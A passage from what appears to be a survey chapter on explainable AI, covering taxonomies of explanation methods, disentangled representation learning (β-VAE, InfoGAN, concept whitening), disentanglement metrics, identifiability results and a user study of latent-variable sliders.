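Sokol and Flach defined explainability more broadly in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), as "insights that lead to understanding". Whether a system meets this definition depends on the abilities and expertise of the person trying to understand it. Researchers still disagree about the terms. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) reports that some studies treat interpretable AI as a subfield of explainable AI, although Rudin and colleagues had called it a mistake to treat interpretable AI, the older field, as part of the newer one. The 2025 survey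 describes differences between the two terms but then does not distinguish them.

### Sorting the steps instead of the methods

Zhong takes another approach. His framework, GFGE, assigns roles to the separate operations that make up an explanation and does not require one label for the whole method. There are five roles:

- data interpretation: establishing what the inputs mean and which changes are possible
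- model interpretation: reading a mechanism that the model itself uses
- output interpretation: recording what the model predicts
- post-hoc analysis: running an additional procedure, such as fitting a surrogate
- aggregation: selecting findings and presenting them to a particular audience

To use LIME, someone first turns the inputs into features that people can read. The method then records the model's outputs for altered copies of an input, fits a surrogate model to them as a post-hoc analysis, and presents the surrogate's weights. It involves no model interpretation because it doesn't use the model's internals.

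Zhong's scheme helps distinguish explanations that look the same. Suppose a bank shows an applicant the rule "if credit use is above 35%, refuse". If a rule list made the decision, the rule is read directly from the model. If the rule comes from a decision tree fitted to imitate a neural network, it comes from post-hoc analysis and may be wrong about the network. The scheme requires a record of where each claim came from, with its assumptions and limits. Many older taxonomies would list both as rule-based explanations, although separately recording the stage at which an explanation is produced would also distinguish them.

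GFGE also removes the conflict over DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. Zhong classes any method that calculates each input's contribution as post-hoc analysis, even if it uses the model's internals. A method's class therefore no longer depends on whether it relies on perturbation or on the model's structure, though that distinction still matters to a developer who needs to know whether the method requires access to the network.

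There is little evidence so far that the framework works. Zhong applied it to many families of methods and compared it with two other frameworks on three deliberately different methods, but he did all the classification himself. Nobody has yet measured whether two people would assign the same roles, and no user study has tested whether the resulting classifications help anyone. Zhong proposes having at least two people independently classify unfamiliar methods under fixed rules. The older taxonomies would be worth testing this way too, given how differently experts have classified TCAV. He also stresses that a method can fit the framework perfectly and still produce false explanations.

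### Two newer cases

Many of these schemes predate the large language models of recent years. Trying to place two later approaches shows which assumptions have aged.

How to classify a language model's written reasoning can depend on the result of an experiment. The reasoning resembles the output of Gilpin and colleagues' explanation-producing systems, some of which also give explanations in sentences. But one of the systems they describe writes its explanation after making the decision, while a chain of thought comes before the answer and may help produce it. If it does, the text is part of the processing that needs explaining. If damaging the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, the text is more like a commentary. The result, and therefore the right class, can change from one question to the next.

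The choice matters because Gilpin and colleagues suggest judging generated explanations by human evaluation or by their similarity to a test set. Reasoning that is merely plausible could score well on either measure.

In Speith's scheme, "local" and "textual" fit written reasoning well, but most of the other categories do not. Written reasoning is not "post-hoc", because the model produces the text itself, without a separate explanation method. The model is not ante-hoc explainable either, because people cannot follow the network's computation. The text is also not a surrogate, a set of importance scores or an example. Zhong treats such a text as an output containing claims that still need evidence, and this view agrees better with the experiments on faithfulness.

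A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few active features. In Gilpin and colleagues' scheme, it explains a representation, and its features are directions in the space of activations, like TCAV's concepts. TCAV users start with a concept and look for its direction, whereas users of a sparse autoencoder have to work out what the directions it finds mean. Gilpin and colleagues propose testing such methods by how well they detect known concepts, which is difficult when nobody has specified the concepts in advance. The aim of finding separate, meaningful variables is closer to that of disentangled representations, but Gilpin and colleagues class those with networks built to produce their own explanations, and the network that a sparse autoencoder is used to study was not built to do that.

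A sparse autoencoder is easy to classify by stage and applicability in Speith's scheme, since it is post-hoc and needs access to the model's activations. Its scope is less clear, because the set of features applies to the whole model but each input activates only a few of them. The scheme also has no suitable entry for the result. A list of active features describes what the network has represented, but it does not measure relevance, because a feature can be active without affecting the prediction. People often study examples that activate a feature to name it, but the examples are a means of interpreting the result.

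Under Zhong's rules, training the autoencoder would be a post-hoc analysis, and connecting its features to things people recognise would be data interpretation. This would at least separate the two steps, but classifying the method cannot reveal whether a feature that someone has named "dorsal fin" also responds to sails.

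## What is a disentangled representation, and why might it make a model explainable?

A variable that responds to both dorsal fins and sails is hard to name because it mixes two properties. Researchers call a representation entangled when its variables mix properties, and disentangled when each variable carries information about at most one generative factor.

The artificial dSprites pictures make the difference easy to see. Suppose that only the size s and the horizontal position p of the white shape vary, and that a network reduces each picture to two numbers. It might compute

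z₁ = s and z₂ = p

or it might compute

z₁ = s + p and z₂ = s − p

The two pairs hold the same information, since adding the second pair together and halving the result gives the size again, so a classifier could work equally well with either. But only the first network's variables have everyday names. If someone adds 2 to z₁ and has each network redraw the picture, the first network's shape grows by 2 and stays where it is, while the second network's shape grows by 1 and moves by 1.

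Whitney (2016) gives a similar example in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, using videos of a room. When someone flips the light switch, every pixel changes, but a representation with a variable for "lights on" would change only in that variable.

### From independent components to symmetries

Gilpin and colleagues describe separating hidden factors as an old problem, and name principal component analysis and independent component analysis among the earlier attempts to solve it. Principal component analysis takes the direction in which the data vary most as its first variable, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The resulting variables are uncorrelated. Independent component analysis sets a stricter condition, that knowing one variable should reveal nothing about the others.

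In their standard forms, both methods compute each variable as a weighted sum of the inputs, which works poorly for images. For example, weighting each white pixel by its column number and adding the results gives the shape's horizontal position multiplied by its area, so even this natural choice of weights mixes position with size.

Neural networks can compute more flexible functions, and Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, made disentangling a general aim for them. They noted that the success of machine learning depends heavily on how the data are represented, and suggested that this is because some representations "entangle and hide" the factors behind the data more than others. They were mainly concerned with learning rather than explanation. What a system learns about one factor usually holds for many settings of the others, so a network that can tell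 large squares from small ones should not have to relearn size for hearts.

Researchers then used the word for years without agreeing on a definition. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, list basic open questions, such as what counts as a factor and whether each factor should have one variable or several. Their definition starts from changes in the world instead of a list of properties. They imagine an object on a grid that can move left and right or up and down, and change colour around a colour wheel. Each change alters one aspect of the object and leaves the rest unchanged. They call such changes symmetries, because the object remains the same object. A representation is disentangled if it splits into separate parts, each of which responds to one kind of change and stays fixed under the others. *Symmetry-Based Representations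 for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) applies the definition to an object's position and size, the same pair as in the dSprites example.

This definition is looser than the one at the start of the section, because a part may contain several variables. The colour part, for example, could be three numbers for red, green and blue. If someone treats all movement as one kind of change, the two position variables may even run diagonally across the grid.

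The definition also rules out some separations that seem natural. Turning a book a quarter turn forwards and then a quarter turn to the side leaves it in a different orientation from the same turns in the opposite order. Because the order of rotations about different axes matters, no representation can give each axis its own independent part. One part has to represent all three-dimensional rotation, though it can still be separate from the part that represents colour.

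Higgins and colleagues define disentanglement only relative to a chosen way of dividing up the changes. One could also divide the grid world's changes into groups that mix colour with position. They regard such a division as unnatural, but their definition does not exclude it. They leave finding the natural division to future work and suggest that a system might discover it by acting on the world and observing what stays the same.

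### Variational autoencoders

A popular way to train disentangled representations starts from the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder turns a picture x into a short list of latent variables z, and the decoder tries to redraw the picture from them. For each variable, the encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ instead of an exact value. The decoder receives

z = μ + σε

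where ε is random noise from a standard bell curve. The noise means that the decoder gets only a blurred reading of each variable.

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, trained such a model to maximise

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) || p(z))

The first term is a reward for reconstruction. Here p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original picture when it knows only z, and E means the average over the noise. The second term is a charge for information. The distribution q(z|x) is the encoder's blurred reading of one picture, and p(z) is a fixed distribution, a standard bell curve for each variable, which does not depend on the picture. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first is from the second. For one variable it comes to

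KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A variable with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture incurs no penalty and carries no information about the picture. A precise reading such as μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 incurs a penalty of 3.8 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), which is multiplied by β. With β = 1, the setting for an ordinary VAE, the reading is worthwhile if it raises the log-probability of the picture by more than 3.8. With β = 4, the threshold rises to 15.2.

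A heavy penalty on information explains why the model encodes less, but not why it should give each factor its own variable. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) offers an explanation. Under a heavy penalty, the model encodes whatever improves the reconstruction most. In dSprites that is position, because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place misplaces nearly all its edges. Size is worth encoding too, but less precisely. The encoder can set the noise σ separately for each variable, but not for combinations of variables. It can therefore encode position precisely and size roughly only if they occupy different variables. If both variables mixed the two factors, both would need low noise, which would increase the penalty.

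To test part of this account, Burgess and colleagues gave a simplified model the true factors and slowly raised the amount of information it could use. At 3.1 nats it reproduced only the shape's position. Size had appeared by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. This confirms that the factors differ in value to the model. It doesn't show that a model without the true factors would separate them, because the researchers supplied them already separated. The account also doesn't explain why horizontal and vertical position would get separate variables, since the model always divided its early capacity equally between them.

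Raising β to separate the factors makes the reconstructed pictures blurrier, and the model may drop factors that change only a few pixels. If β is too high, the factors become entangled again, because the model has too little capacity to keep them apart. Higgins and colleagues therefore recommend choosing β with the help of some labelled pictures or, if there are none, by changing one variable at a time and looking at the results. Burgess and colleagues reduce the loss in reconstruction quality by gradually increasing the amount of information permitted during training, so that the model can add new factors while keeping the earlier ones separate.

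### InfoGAN and the problem of rotated axes

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) instead builds on a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into pictures and a second network tries to tell these pictures from real ones. The generator can use the random numbers in any way that produces convincing pictures, so a single number need not control anything recognisable.

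InfoGAN sets a few of the random numbers apart as a code c and rewards the generator for making the code recoverable from the picture. The reward is the mutual information between them:

I(c; picture) = H(c) − H(c | picture)

H(c) is the entropy of the code, the uncertainty about it before anyone sees the picture, and H(c | picture) is the uncertainty remaining afterwards. The difference between them is hard to compute exactly, so another network predicts the code from each picture, and the quality of its predictions gives a lower bound on the difference.

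For handwritten digits, the researchers used one code with ten possible values and two codes that varied continuously. They gave the system no labels. After training, the ten values matched the ten digits closely enough to classify real digits with a 5% error rate. One continuous code controlled the slant of the digit and the other its width. The researchers named these codes once they had seen what each one changed.

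Recoverable codes can still be entangled. In the opening example, s + p and s − p contain as much information about the picture as s and p do. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) show in *Where and What?* that requiring the variables to be independent does not prevent entanglement either. They take a model with one variable for the colour of a wall and another for the colour of the floor, both following standard bell curves, and rotate the axes. The new variables are just as independent as the old ones, but each now changes both colours. The paper links this to an earlier proof that no method can avoid this kind of problem without labels or further assumptions.

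### Concept whitening

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduced concept whitening, which uses labels to choose the axes directly. A user collects example pictures for each concept, such as "bed" or "airplane". The method then changes one layer of an image classifier in two steps. The first step, whitening, transforms the activations so that every variable has an average of zero and a variance of one, and no two are correlated. Whitened data stay white under any rotation, so the second step can rotate the axes until pictures of beds score as high as possible on the first axis, pictures of airplanes on the second, and so on.

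The examples can come from a separate collection, so the classifier's main training data need no concept labels. The researchers put the new layer into already trained networks and trained them for at most one more pass through the training data. The modified networks were about as accurate as the originals.

The pictures that score highest on an axis show what the network detects at that depth in place of the concept. In an early layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or silver objects on a blue background, and the "bed" axis to warm colours. The label on an axis can therefore be more specific than what the axis detects. A white boat on blue water might score highly as an "airplane" in that layer.

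The post-hoc method TCAV looks for the direction of "striped" in an already trained network, whereas concept whitening changes the network itself. Chen and colleagues object that methods like TCAV assume the network keeps each concept in one easily separated region, although nothing in its training encouraged this. Concept whitening makes that assumption more likely to hold.

### Measuring disentanglement

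Higgins and colleagues' test for β-VAE takes pairs of dSprites pictures that share one factor, such as size, and differ at random in the others. The variable for size should then differ less within the pairs than the other variables do. A simple linear classifier predicts the shared factor from the average differences, and its accuracy is the score.

| Representation | Score |
|---|---|
| True factors | 100% |
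| DC-IGN | 99.3% |
| β-VAE (β = 4) | 99.2% |
| Principal component analysis | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.6% |
| Raw pixels | 45.8% |
| Independent component analysis | 42.0% |

DC-IGN was trained with information that β-VAE was not given. Whitney explains that only one known factor changed within each batch of training pictures, and that the method held all variables constant except those assigned to that factor. This forced the assigned variables to account for the change.

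The scores overstate how disentangled some of the representations are. The classifier can combine several variables, so it can identify a factor easily even if that factor has no variable of its own. This may be why principal component analysis did so well. Even β-VAE, which got an almost perfect score, had variables for position, size and rotation but none that the researchers could assign to shape alone. Two variables together represented rotation, roughly as the sine and cosine of an angle. They went through a full cycle in one turn for a heart but in a quarter turn for a square, so a person would need to know the shape before reading off the angle.

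Two later measures look at individual variables more closely. DCI, named after disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, trains a model to predict each factor from all the variables and records how much each variable contributes. Informativeness is the accuracy of these predictions. Disentanglement asks whether a variable matters for only one factor. If Pⱼ is the share of a variable's importance that goes to factor j, and there are K factors, its score is

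disentanglement = 1 + Σ Pⱼ log_K Pⱼ

With five factors, a variable scores 1 if it matters only for size, 1 − log₅ 2 (about 0.57) if it matters equally for size and position, and 0 if it matters equally for all five. Completeness applies the same formula in the other direction to test whether a factor depends on only one variable.

The mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two variables that carry the most information about a factor:

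gap = (highest information − second-highest information) / entropy of the factor

The final score is the average gap over all factors. Suppose a factor has four equally likely values, so that its entropy is 2 bits. If one variable carries all 2 bits and the others carry none, the gap is (2 − 0)/2 = 1. If the two best variables carry 1.2 and 1.0 bits, the gap is (1.2 − 1.0)/2 = 0.1. In the second case, there is little reason to name the best variable after the factor, because another variable carries almost as much information about it.

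The two measures can disagree. For example, one variable could number the 18 combinations of three shapes and six sizes, while no other variable carries information about either factor. The gap would be 1 for both shape and size, although the variable mixes them, whereas DCI's disentanglement score would be about 0.57 if both factors mattered equally. The result is reversed for β-VAE's two rotation variables. Each concerns only rotation and so counts as disentangled, but the gap for rotation is close to zero because both carry about the same amount of information. MIG is high when each factor is captured by a single variable, and it isn't directly lowered when that variable also captures another factor. Interpreting a variable on its own requires both that it captures only one factor and that no other variable captures that factor.

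Few real datasets come with a list of true factors, so some researchers have looked for measures that don't need one. Zhu and colleagues change each variable in small steps and add up how much the picture appears to change, assuming that meaningful variables produce simpler changes than mixtures do. Across 1,800 models trained on dSprites, the measure's rank correlation with DCI was only 0.44, because a model can look simple by ignoring some of the factors. Among models with more than four active variables, the correlation was 0.72.

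Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, extended the idea to tables as well as images. One of their methods varies a single latent variable, decodes the results, and records how much each input feature changes. In a table of patients, this could show that one variable affects only the columns about blood pressure. The researchers train the model several times, match up the variables across runs because their order can change, and combine the results into a single separation index. They report that the index agrees well with measures that use the true factors, but this can be checked only on artificial data, where those factors are known. The index also measures separation among input features, which can differ from separation among factors. For example, an object's position and size affect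 many of the same pixels, even when each has its own variable.

### From separate variables to reasons

Rudin and colleagues' survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* illustrates what disentanglement could add to an explanation. If a network had separate inner variables for "bed", "lamp", "curtain" and "nightstand", it could label a photograph "bedroom" because the photograph contains a bed and a lamp. ResNet's equivalent reason would be something like "variable 731".

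Some invented numbers show how much depends on the choice of variables. Suppose the last step of the network is

bedroom score = 3 × bed + 1 × lamp

and a photograph has a value of 1 for each. The score is 4, of which the bed contributes 3 and the lamp 1. Another network might use u = bed + lamp and v = bed − lamp, and compute

bedroom score = 2 × u + 1 × v

The second network gives every photograph the same score as the first. For this one, u is 2 and v is 0, so u contributes all 4 points and v none. This breakdown is accurate, but it gives a person no reason she could check against the picture. With the first network, she can also see what would happen without the lamp by setting one variable to zero, which lowers the score to 3. Setting u to zero in the second network corresponds to no change she could easily describe.

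Disentanglement may therefore make a model more explainable because people can name a separate variable, change it alone, and cite it as a reason. In Lipton's terms, disentanglement makes a layer decomposable. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) goes further and lists disentangled representation learning among inherently interpretable models, alongside decision trees.

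That classification is generous, because the readable layer is only one part of the model. The network still gets from pixels to "bed" through a long computation that nobody can follow by hand. Rudin and colleagues point out that the steps from the concepts to the final answer often remain a black box too. A weighted sum like the one above would make those steps readable, but it may be too simple for the task. Chen and colleagues accept that concept whitening helps people understand what a network is doing but doesn't fully explain its computations.

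Rudin and colleagues advise against training a separate detector for each concept, though this seems an easy way to get a layer of named variables. To recognise a bedroom, a network might need only the light of a lamp and not the lamp itself. A lamp detector would then discard the light, for example when the lamp is just outside the frame, and the predictions could get worse. An explanation that mentioned the lamp would also miss the light, which the network would otherwise have used.

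Accurate detectors do not guarantee separation either. Beds and lamps often appear together, so a "lamp" variable can be right most of the time while responding partly to beds. An explanation that cites the lamp would then give it credit for the bed's influence. Such correlations also cause trouble for methods that learn without labels, since these methods usually look for factors that vary independently. According to Rudin and colleagues, this may be one reason such methods had worked only on fairly simple images, such as faces or single objects, and not on whole scenes.

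Learning without labels would be most valuable where nobody knows the right concepts yet. Rudin and colleagues describe a network that predicts whether a material will block certain frequencies of vibration. Its inner variables match geometric patterns in the material's structure. No one had specified those patterns in advance, so the variables could give scientists new ideas about what to look for.

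A variable can also be perfectly separate from the others and still mean little to people, so researchers have to test directly whether people understand it. Whitney suggests that the best single factor for predicting share prices might be a complicated blend of news coverage, consumer confidence and the chance of a rise in interest rates. Using a separate variable for each of these would be easier to understand but might describe the market's real sources of variation less accurately.

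## Can a model learn disentangled factors without being told what they are?

β-VAE and InfoGAN look for the factors behind a set of pictures without using labels. The hope is that training a model to describe pictures with a few independent variables will lead it to the real factors, such as size and position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone can never guarantee this.

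They proved that two or more factors that vary continuously and independently of each other can be recombined in infinitely many ways into new variables with exactly the same distribution, even though each new variable depends on every factor. A method given only the data cannot tell the original factors from a recombination. To find the original factors, it also needs assumptions about both the model and the data.

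### Rotating two factors

Suppose that only the size z₁ and the horizontal position z₂ of a shape vary, and that each follows a standard bell curve independently of the other. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the centre, so a plot of many pictures by size and position is a round cloud. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

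u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², the cloud looks the same along the new axes. Like the old variables, the new ones are independent and follow standard bell curves.

Now let g be a decoder that draws a picture from the true size and position. A second decoder can undo the rotation and then draw the same picture:

g′(u₁, u₂) = g((u₁ − u₂)/√2, (u₁ + u₂)/√2)

The two decoders produce the same pictures equally often, so we can't tell from unlabelled pictures, however many we have, which decoder matches the way the data arose. But the new variables, u₁ and u₂, each mix size and position, so if the shape grows by one unit without moving, u₁ rises by 0.71 and u₂ falls by 0.71.

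The argument also holds for any other continuous distribution, not just bell curves. One can convert each factor to its percentile, replace that with the value at the same percentile of a bell curve, rotate, and convert back. Almost any angle works, so there are infinitely many recombinations.

Assumptions about the model can favor one representation over others that fit the data equally well. For example, Burgess and colleagues argue that β-VAE's separate noise setting for each latent variable may help it represent position and size separately.

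A problem is identifiable if the data and the assumptions fix one solution, up to harmless changes such as reordering the variables. Independent component analysis is identifiable when the data are weighted sums of independent factors that are not normally distributed. The percentile trick fails there because it requires a nonlinear decoder, and a weighted sum is linear. If the decoder can be any neural network, these assumptions about the factors are no longer enough to make them identifiable.

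### An experiment with 12,600 models

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but methods might still succeed in practice if real data and common network designs happen to favour the right solution. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, using six kinds of variational autoencoder, including β-VAE, and seven datasets of artificial images and photographs of toys. They trained each kind on each dataset with six strengths of the penalty meant to encourage disentanglement, and with 50 random seeds for each strength. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

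On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A model with poor settings could therefore outscore one with good settings just because it had a luckier seed.

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognise the lucky runs without labels. For instance, how well a model reproduced its input images had no consistent relation to how disentangled it was. They also reused the settings that had scored best in an earlier test. A new run with these settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials when the data and the measure of disentanglement stayed the same. The figure fell to 59.3% on different data, and to 54.9% when both the data and the measure changed. Choosing at random would give at least 50%.

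The penalties made the noisy readings that the decoder receives nearly uncorrelated, as intended. But the average readings, which researchers normally use as the representation, often remained correlated.

The study used one network design and a fixed range of settings, so other choices might have done better. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), reached the same conclusions after covering more than 14,000 models and adding photographs of a real robot arm.

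These results change how to interpret earlier successes. A person who tries several settings of β-VAE and keeps the model whose variables look meaningful supplies information about the factors, even without labeling anything.

### A few labels

One remedy is to supply that information explicitly, by labelling some pictures with the shape's size and position. The rotated solution is then easy to detect, because each of its variables will vary with both labels. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, tested how many labels this takes by training over 52,000 models on four data sets.

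They first trained models without labels and used the labels only to choose among them. A hundred labelled pictures (for dSprites, about 0.01% of the collection) were enough to identify good models. They then added the labels to the training objective, which rewarded the model for matching its variables to the labelled factors. In 70.5% of trials with 100 labels, this worked better than using the labels only for selection.

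Training on imprecise labels still gave better results in 64.8% of trials when the researchers sorted each factor's values into at most five groups, and in 67.5% when each label had a 10% chance of being random. The advantage disappeared when the labels covered only two of the factors.

Other evidence suggests that models need more labels. *Is Disentanglement all you need?* reports that two kinds of model needed labels for almost 40% of the training data to predict concepts with an average accuracy above 60%. One was trained directly on concept labels and the other on pairs of pictures that differed in a few concepts. The two studies measured different things, and a model can separate factors fairly well without allowing accurate predictions of their values.

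All these methods assume that someone knows the factors and can recognise them. *Is Disentanglement all you need?* argues that people label what they perceive, which may differ from the factors that generated the data, as with the rotation of a square in dSprites.

### Pairs of pictures

Knowing that two pictures have something in common can also be enough. If a shape has the same size in both pictures but has moved by one unit, the true factors differ only in z₂, while u₁ and u₂ both differ by 0.71. A model that is allowed to change only one variable between the pictures therefore cannot use the rotated variables u₁ and u₂.

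In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello, Poole and colleagues proved that a model can identify the factors from pairs of pictures that share some of them, except for the factors' order and the scale on which each is measured. The model has to know how many factors change between the pictures, but not which ones. The proof also requires unlimited data, enough variety in which factors the pairs share, and continuous factors that can in principle be recovered exactly from a picture. The dSprites dataset doesn't meet the last condition, because one of its factors, shape, is not continuous.

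Their practical method does not need to know how many factors changed. It encodes both pictures and measures the difference δ between the two readings of each variable. Variables count as shared if their difference is below

τ = ½ (largest δ + smallest δ)

and the method replaces their two readings with an average. The table gives median DCI disentanglement scores, out of a possible 100%.

| Data set | β-VAE | Best method without pairs | Method trained on pairs |
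|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 18.6% | 30.4% | 47.9% |
| Cars3D (drawings of cars) | 22.5% | 27.8% | 54.0% |
| SmallNORB (photographs of toys) | 28.0% | 32.7% | 33.8% |

Pairs helped a lot on the first two data sets but hardly at all on the third. Even at the best median score, much mixing between factors remained. The researchers created the pairs themselves by changing some of the known factors. Neighbouring video frames might provide natural pairs, but only if few factors change between them. False information can lower performance, as it did for an older method when the researchers specified that only one particular factor had changed, although others had changed too.

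*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents a general theory that helps predict when partial information about the factors will guarantee disentanglement. The theory covers labels for some factors, pairs of examples that share a factor, and pairs ranked by a factor.

### Groups, interventions and sparse effects

Another kind of help comes from an auxiliary variable, which is extra information recorded with each example, such as where or when someone took a picture. Suppose that the pictures come from two places. Position has a variance of 1 in both, but size has a variance of 1 in the first place and 4 in the second. In the second place, the covariance of the rotated variables is

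(variance of position − variance of size)/2 = (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5

so they are no longer independent. A model that requires independent variables within each place has to reject this rotation. The approach assumes that the factors are independent within each group and that their distributions differ enough between groups.

The identifiable VAE uses auxiliary information. Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, credit it with an appealing guarantee but cite experiments in which its variables sometimes carried no information about the data. Their own method uses auxiliary information more directly, by tying one latent variable to each known quantity, such as the stellar mass of the galaxy in an image. It leaves the rest of the representation entangled, so it can make known factors easier to study but doesn't separate the unknown ones.

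So far the factors have been independent, which is often unrealistic. Causal representation learning tries to recover factors that may influence one another, along with those influences. For example, if a lamp comes on only when a robot arm is raised, ordinary pictures never show the lamp on with the arm down. An experimenter can produce that combination by switching the lamp on by hand, which gives evidence that the lamp and arm are separate factors. Setting a factor directly is called an intervention.

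*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang, 2022) proved that interventions which fix a factor's value can identify the factor up to order and scale. Weaker interventions, which only alter how a factor responds to its causes, may leave it mixed with a few others. According to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), the same work showed that without interventions, if the data are polynomial functions of the factors, one can recover the factors only up to an affine transformation, which can still mix all of them.

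The number of interventions required is a practical obstacle. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) shows that for two factors, one perfect intervention on each can be enough to identify them under certain conditions, even if the learner does not know which factor each intervention affected. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) covers more factors and places no restriction on how they produce the data, but it requires two interventions on each factor, so a scene with 100 factors would need 200. The paper's tests used synthetic data.

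Researchers can also assume sparsity, meaning that each factor or action directly affects only a few other factors. If pressing a button moves the shape without changing its size, the button affects one true factor but both rotated variables. A model trained to use fewer connections would then choose the true factors. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) lists sparsity among the assumptions for which theorists have proved strong guarantees. Assuming sparsity helps little if most actions affect many factors at once.

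### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks show a gap between these guarantees and what the methods achieve. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos for which every causal factor is known. Its 24 scenes include people indoors, physics experiments, robots and road traffic, and have between 3 and 129 latent variables. Most earlier benchmarks had ten or fewer. The paper compares several methods and concludes that they remain difficult to apply, especially when the pictures are complex.

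*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for sequences in which several factors change. Earlier work on video had mostly separated what stays the same, such as a person's identity, from what changes, such as their expression. The benchmark divides both groups further, for example the first into age and sex and the second into head movement and smile. It compares six methods on six data sets of video, audio and measurements over time.

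After training a model in such tests, someone still has to find out which variables go with which factor. Barami and colleagues automated this step. For one existing method, automatic matching scored slightly higher than manual matching, with 0.70 against 0.69 in one test and 0.71 against 0.67 in another. But the matching needs labels or a separately trained model that can recognise the factors. For videos without labels, the team uses a vision-language model to propose factors such as hair colour and judge the results. This saves human effort, but the factors depend on what that model can recognise and name.

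The scores themselves can mislead. Joshi and colleagues tested common measures on representations that they had constructed by formula, so they knew the right verdict in advance. One popular measure, the mean correlation coefficient, matches each variable with a factor and averages the correlations. Suppose that a representation consists of 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂, so that both variables mix both factors. If the factors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the score is

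(2 + ρ)/√(5 + 4ρ)

This value is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when they have a correlation of 0.9, although the mixing is the same. DCI's disentanglement score has other weaknesses. It penalised good representations when the factors were correlated, and it was perfect for a representation that had lost nine of its ten factors.

Correctly identifying the factors does not guarantee a correct causal model. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which a method can recover the factors up to order and scale, but the resulting model is not valid for the interventions in question. Ruling this out requires further assumptions.

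### More than one correct description

Sometimes several sets of factors are equally right. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a resistor in an electrical circuit, where sensors respond to temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines the resistance, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. One network might represent the circuit by temperature and current, and another by resistance and voltage. Either pair could be calculated from the other. Which description is better depends on its use.

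The rotated variables are different, because no one would normally name a property like "size plus position". An equally accurate network may still use such a variable, and an explanation that cites it may be faithful to that network, but that doesn't mean the variable corresponds to a single property of the world.

That conclusion needs further support, such as independent measurements of the property or an experiment that changes only that property and checks which variables respond. Finding the same variable again after training with new seeds is weaker evidence, because it shows that the result was not a fluke of one run, but the network's design may bias every run in the same way. The same caution applies to the features of sparse autoencoders, which can also differ between training runs.

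## Is a disentangled model one that people understand?

Measures of disentanglement such as DCI compare a model's variables with the true factors, so researchers can calculate them without anyone trying to use the model. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested people directly by giving them a slider for each latent variable and asking them to turn one picture into another.

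### Matching a picture with sliders

The screen showed a starting picture, a target, and the percentage of agreement between them. Whenever a participant moved a slider, the model redrew the starting picture. On dSprites, participants had to reach 90% agreement but could skip to the next target after 30 seconds of trying. Someone who knows that the second slider controls size can set it straight away, while others have to experiment.

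The researchers compared three models with five variables each. One used the true factors, and one was a variational autoencoder. The third was a plain autoencoder, which learns to compress pictures and redraw them but has no penalty on information. They repeated the test with Sinelines, a collection of curves that they made by adding a wave to a straight line:

x_t = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

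The five factors here are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. For each dataset, 15 people recruited online used all three models in random order, with five targets per model.

| Model | dSprites: targets reached | dSprites: DCI | Sinelines: targets reached | Sinelines: DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True factors | 75% | 1.00 | 83% | 1.00 |
| Variational autoencoder | 51% | 0.40 | 63% | 0.40 |
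| Plain autoencoder | 15% | 0.14 | 34% | 0.21 |

People did better with the more disentangled models. On both datasets, they clearly did better with the true factors than with the plain autoencoder, but the evidence that the variational autoencoder falls between the two is weaker.

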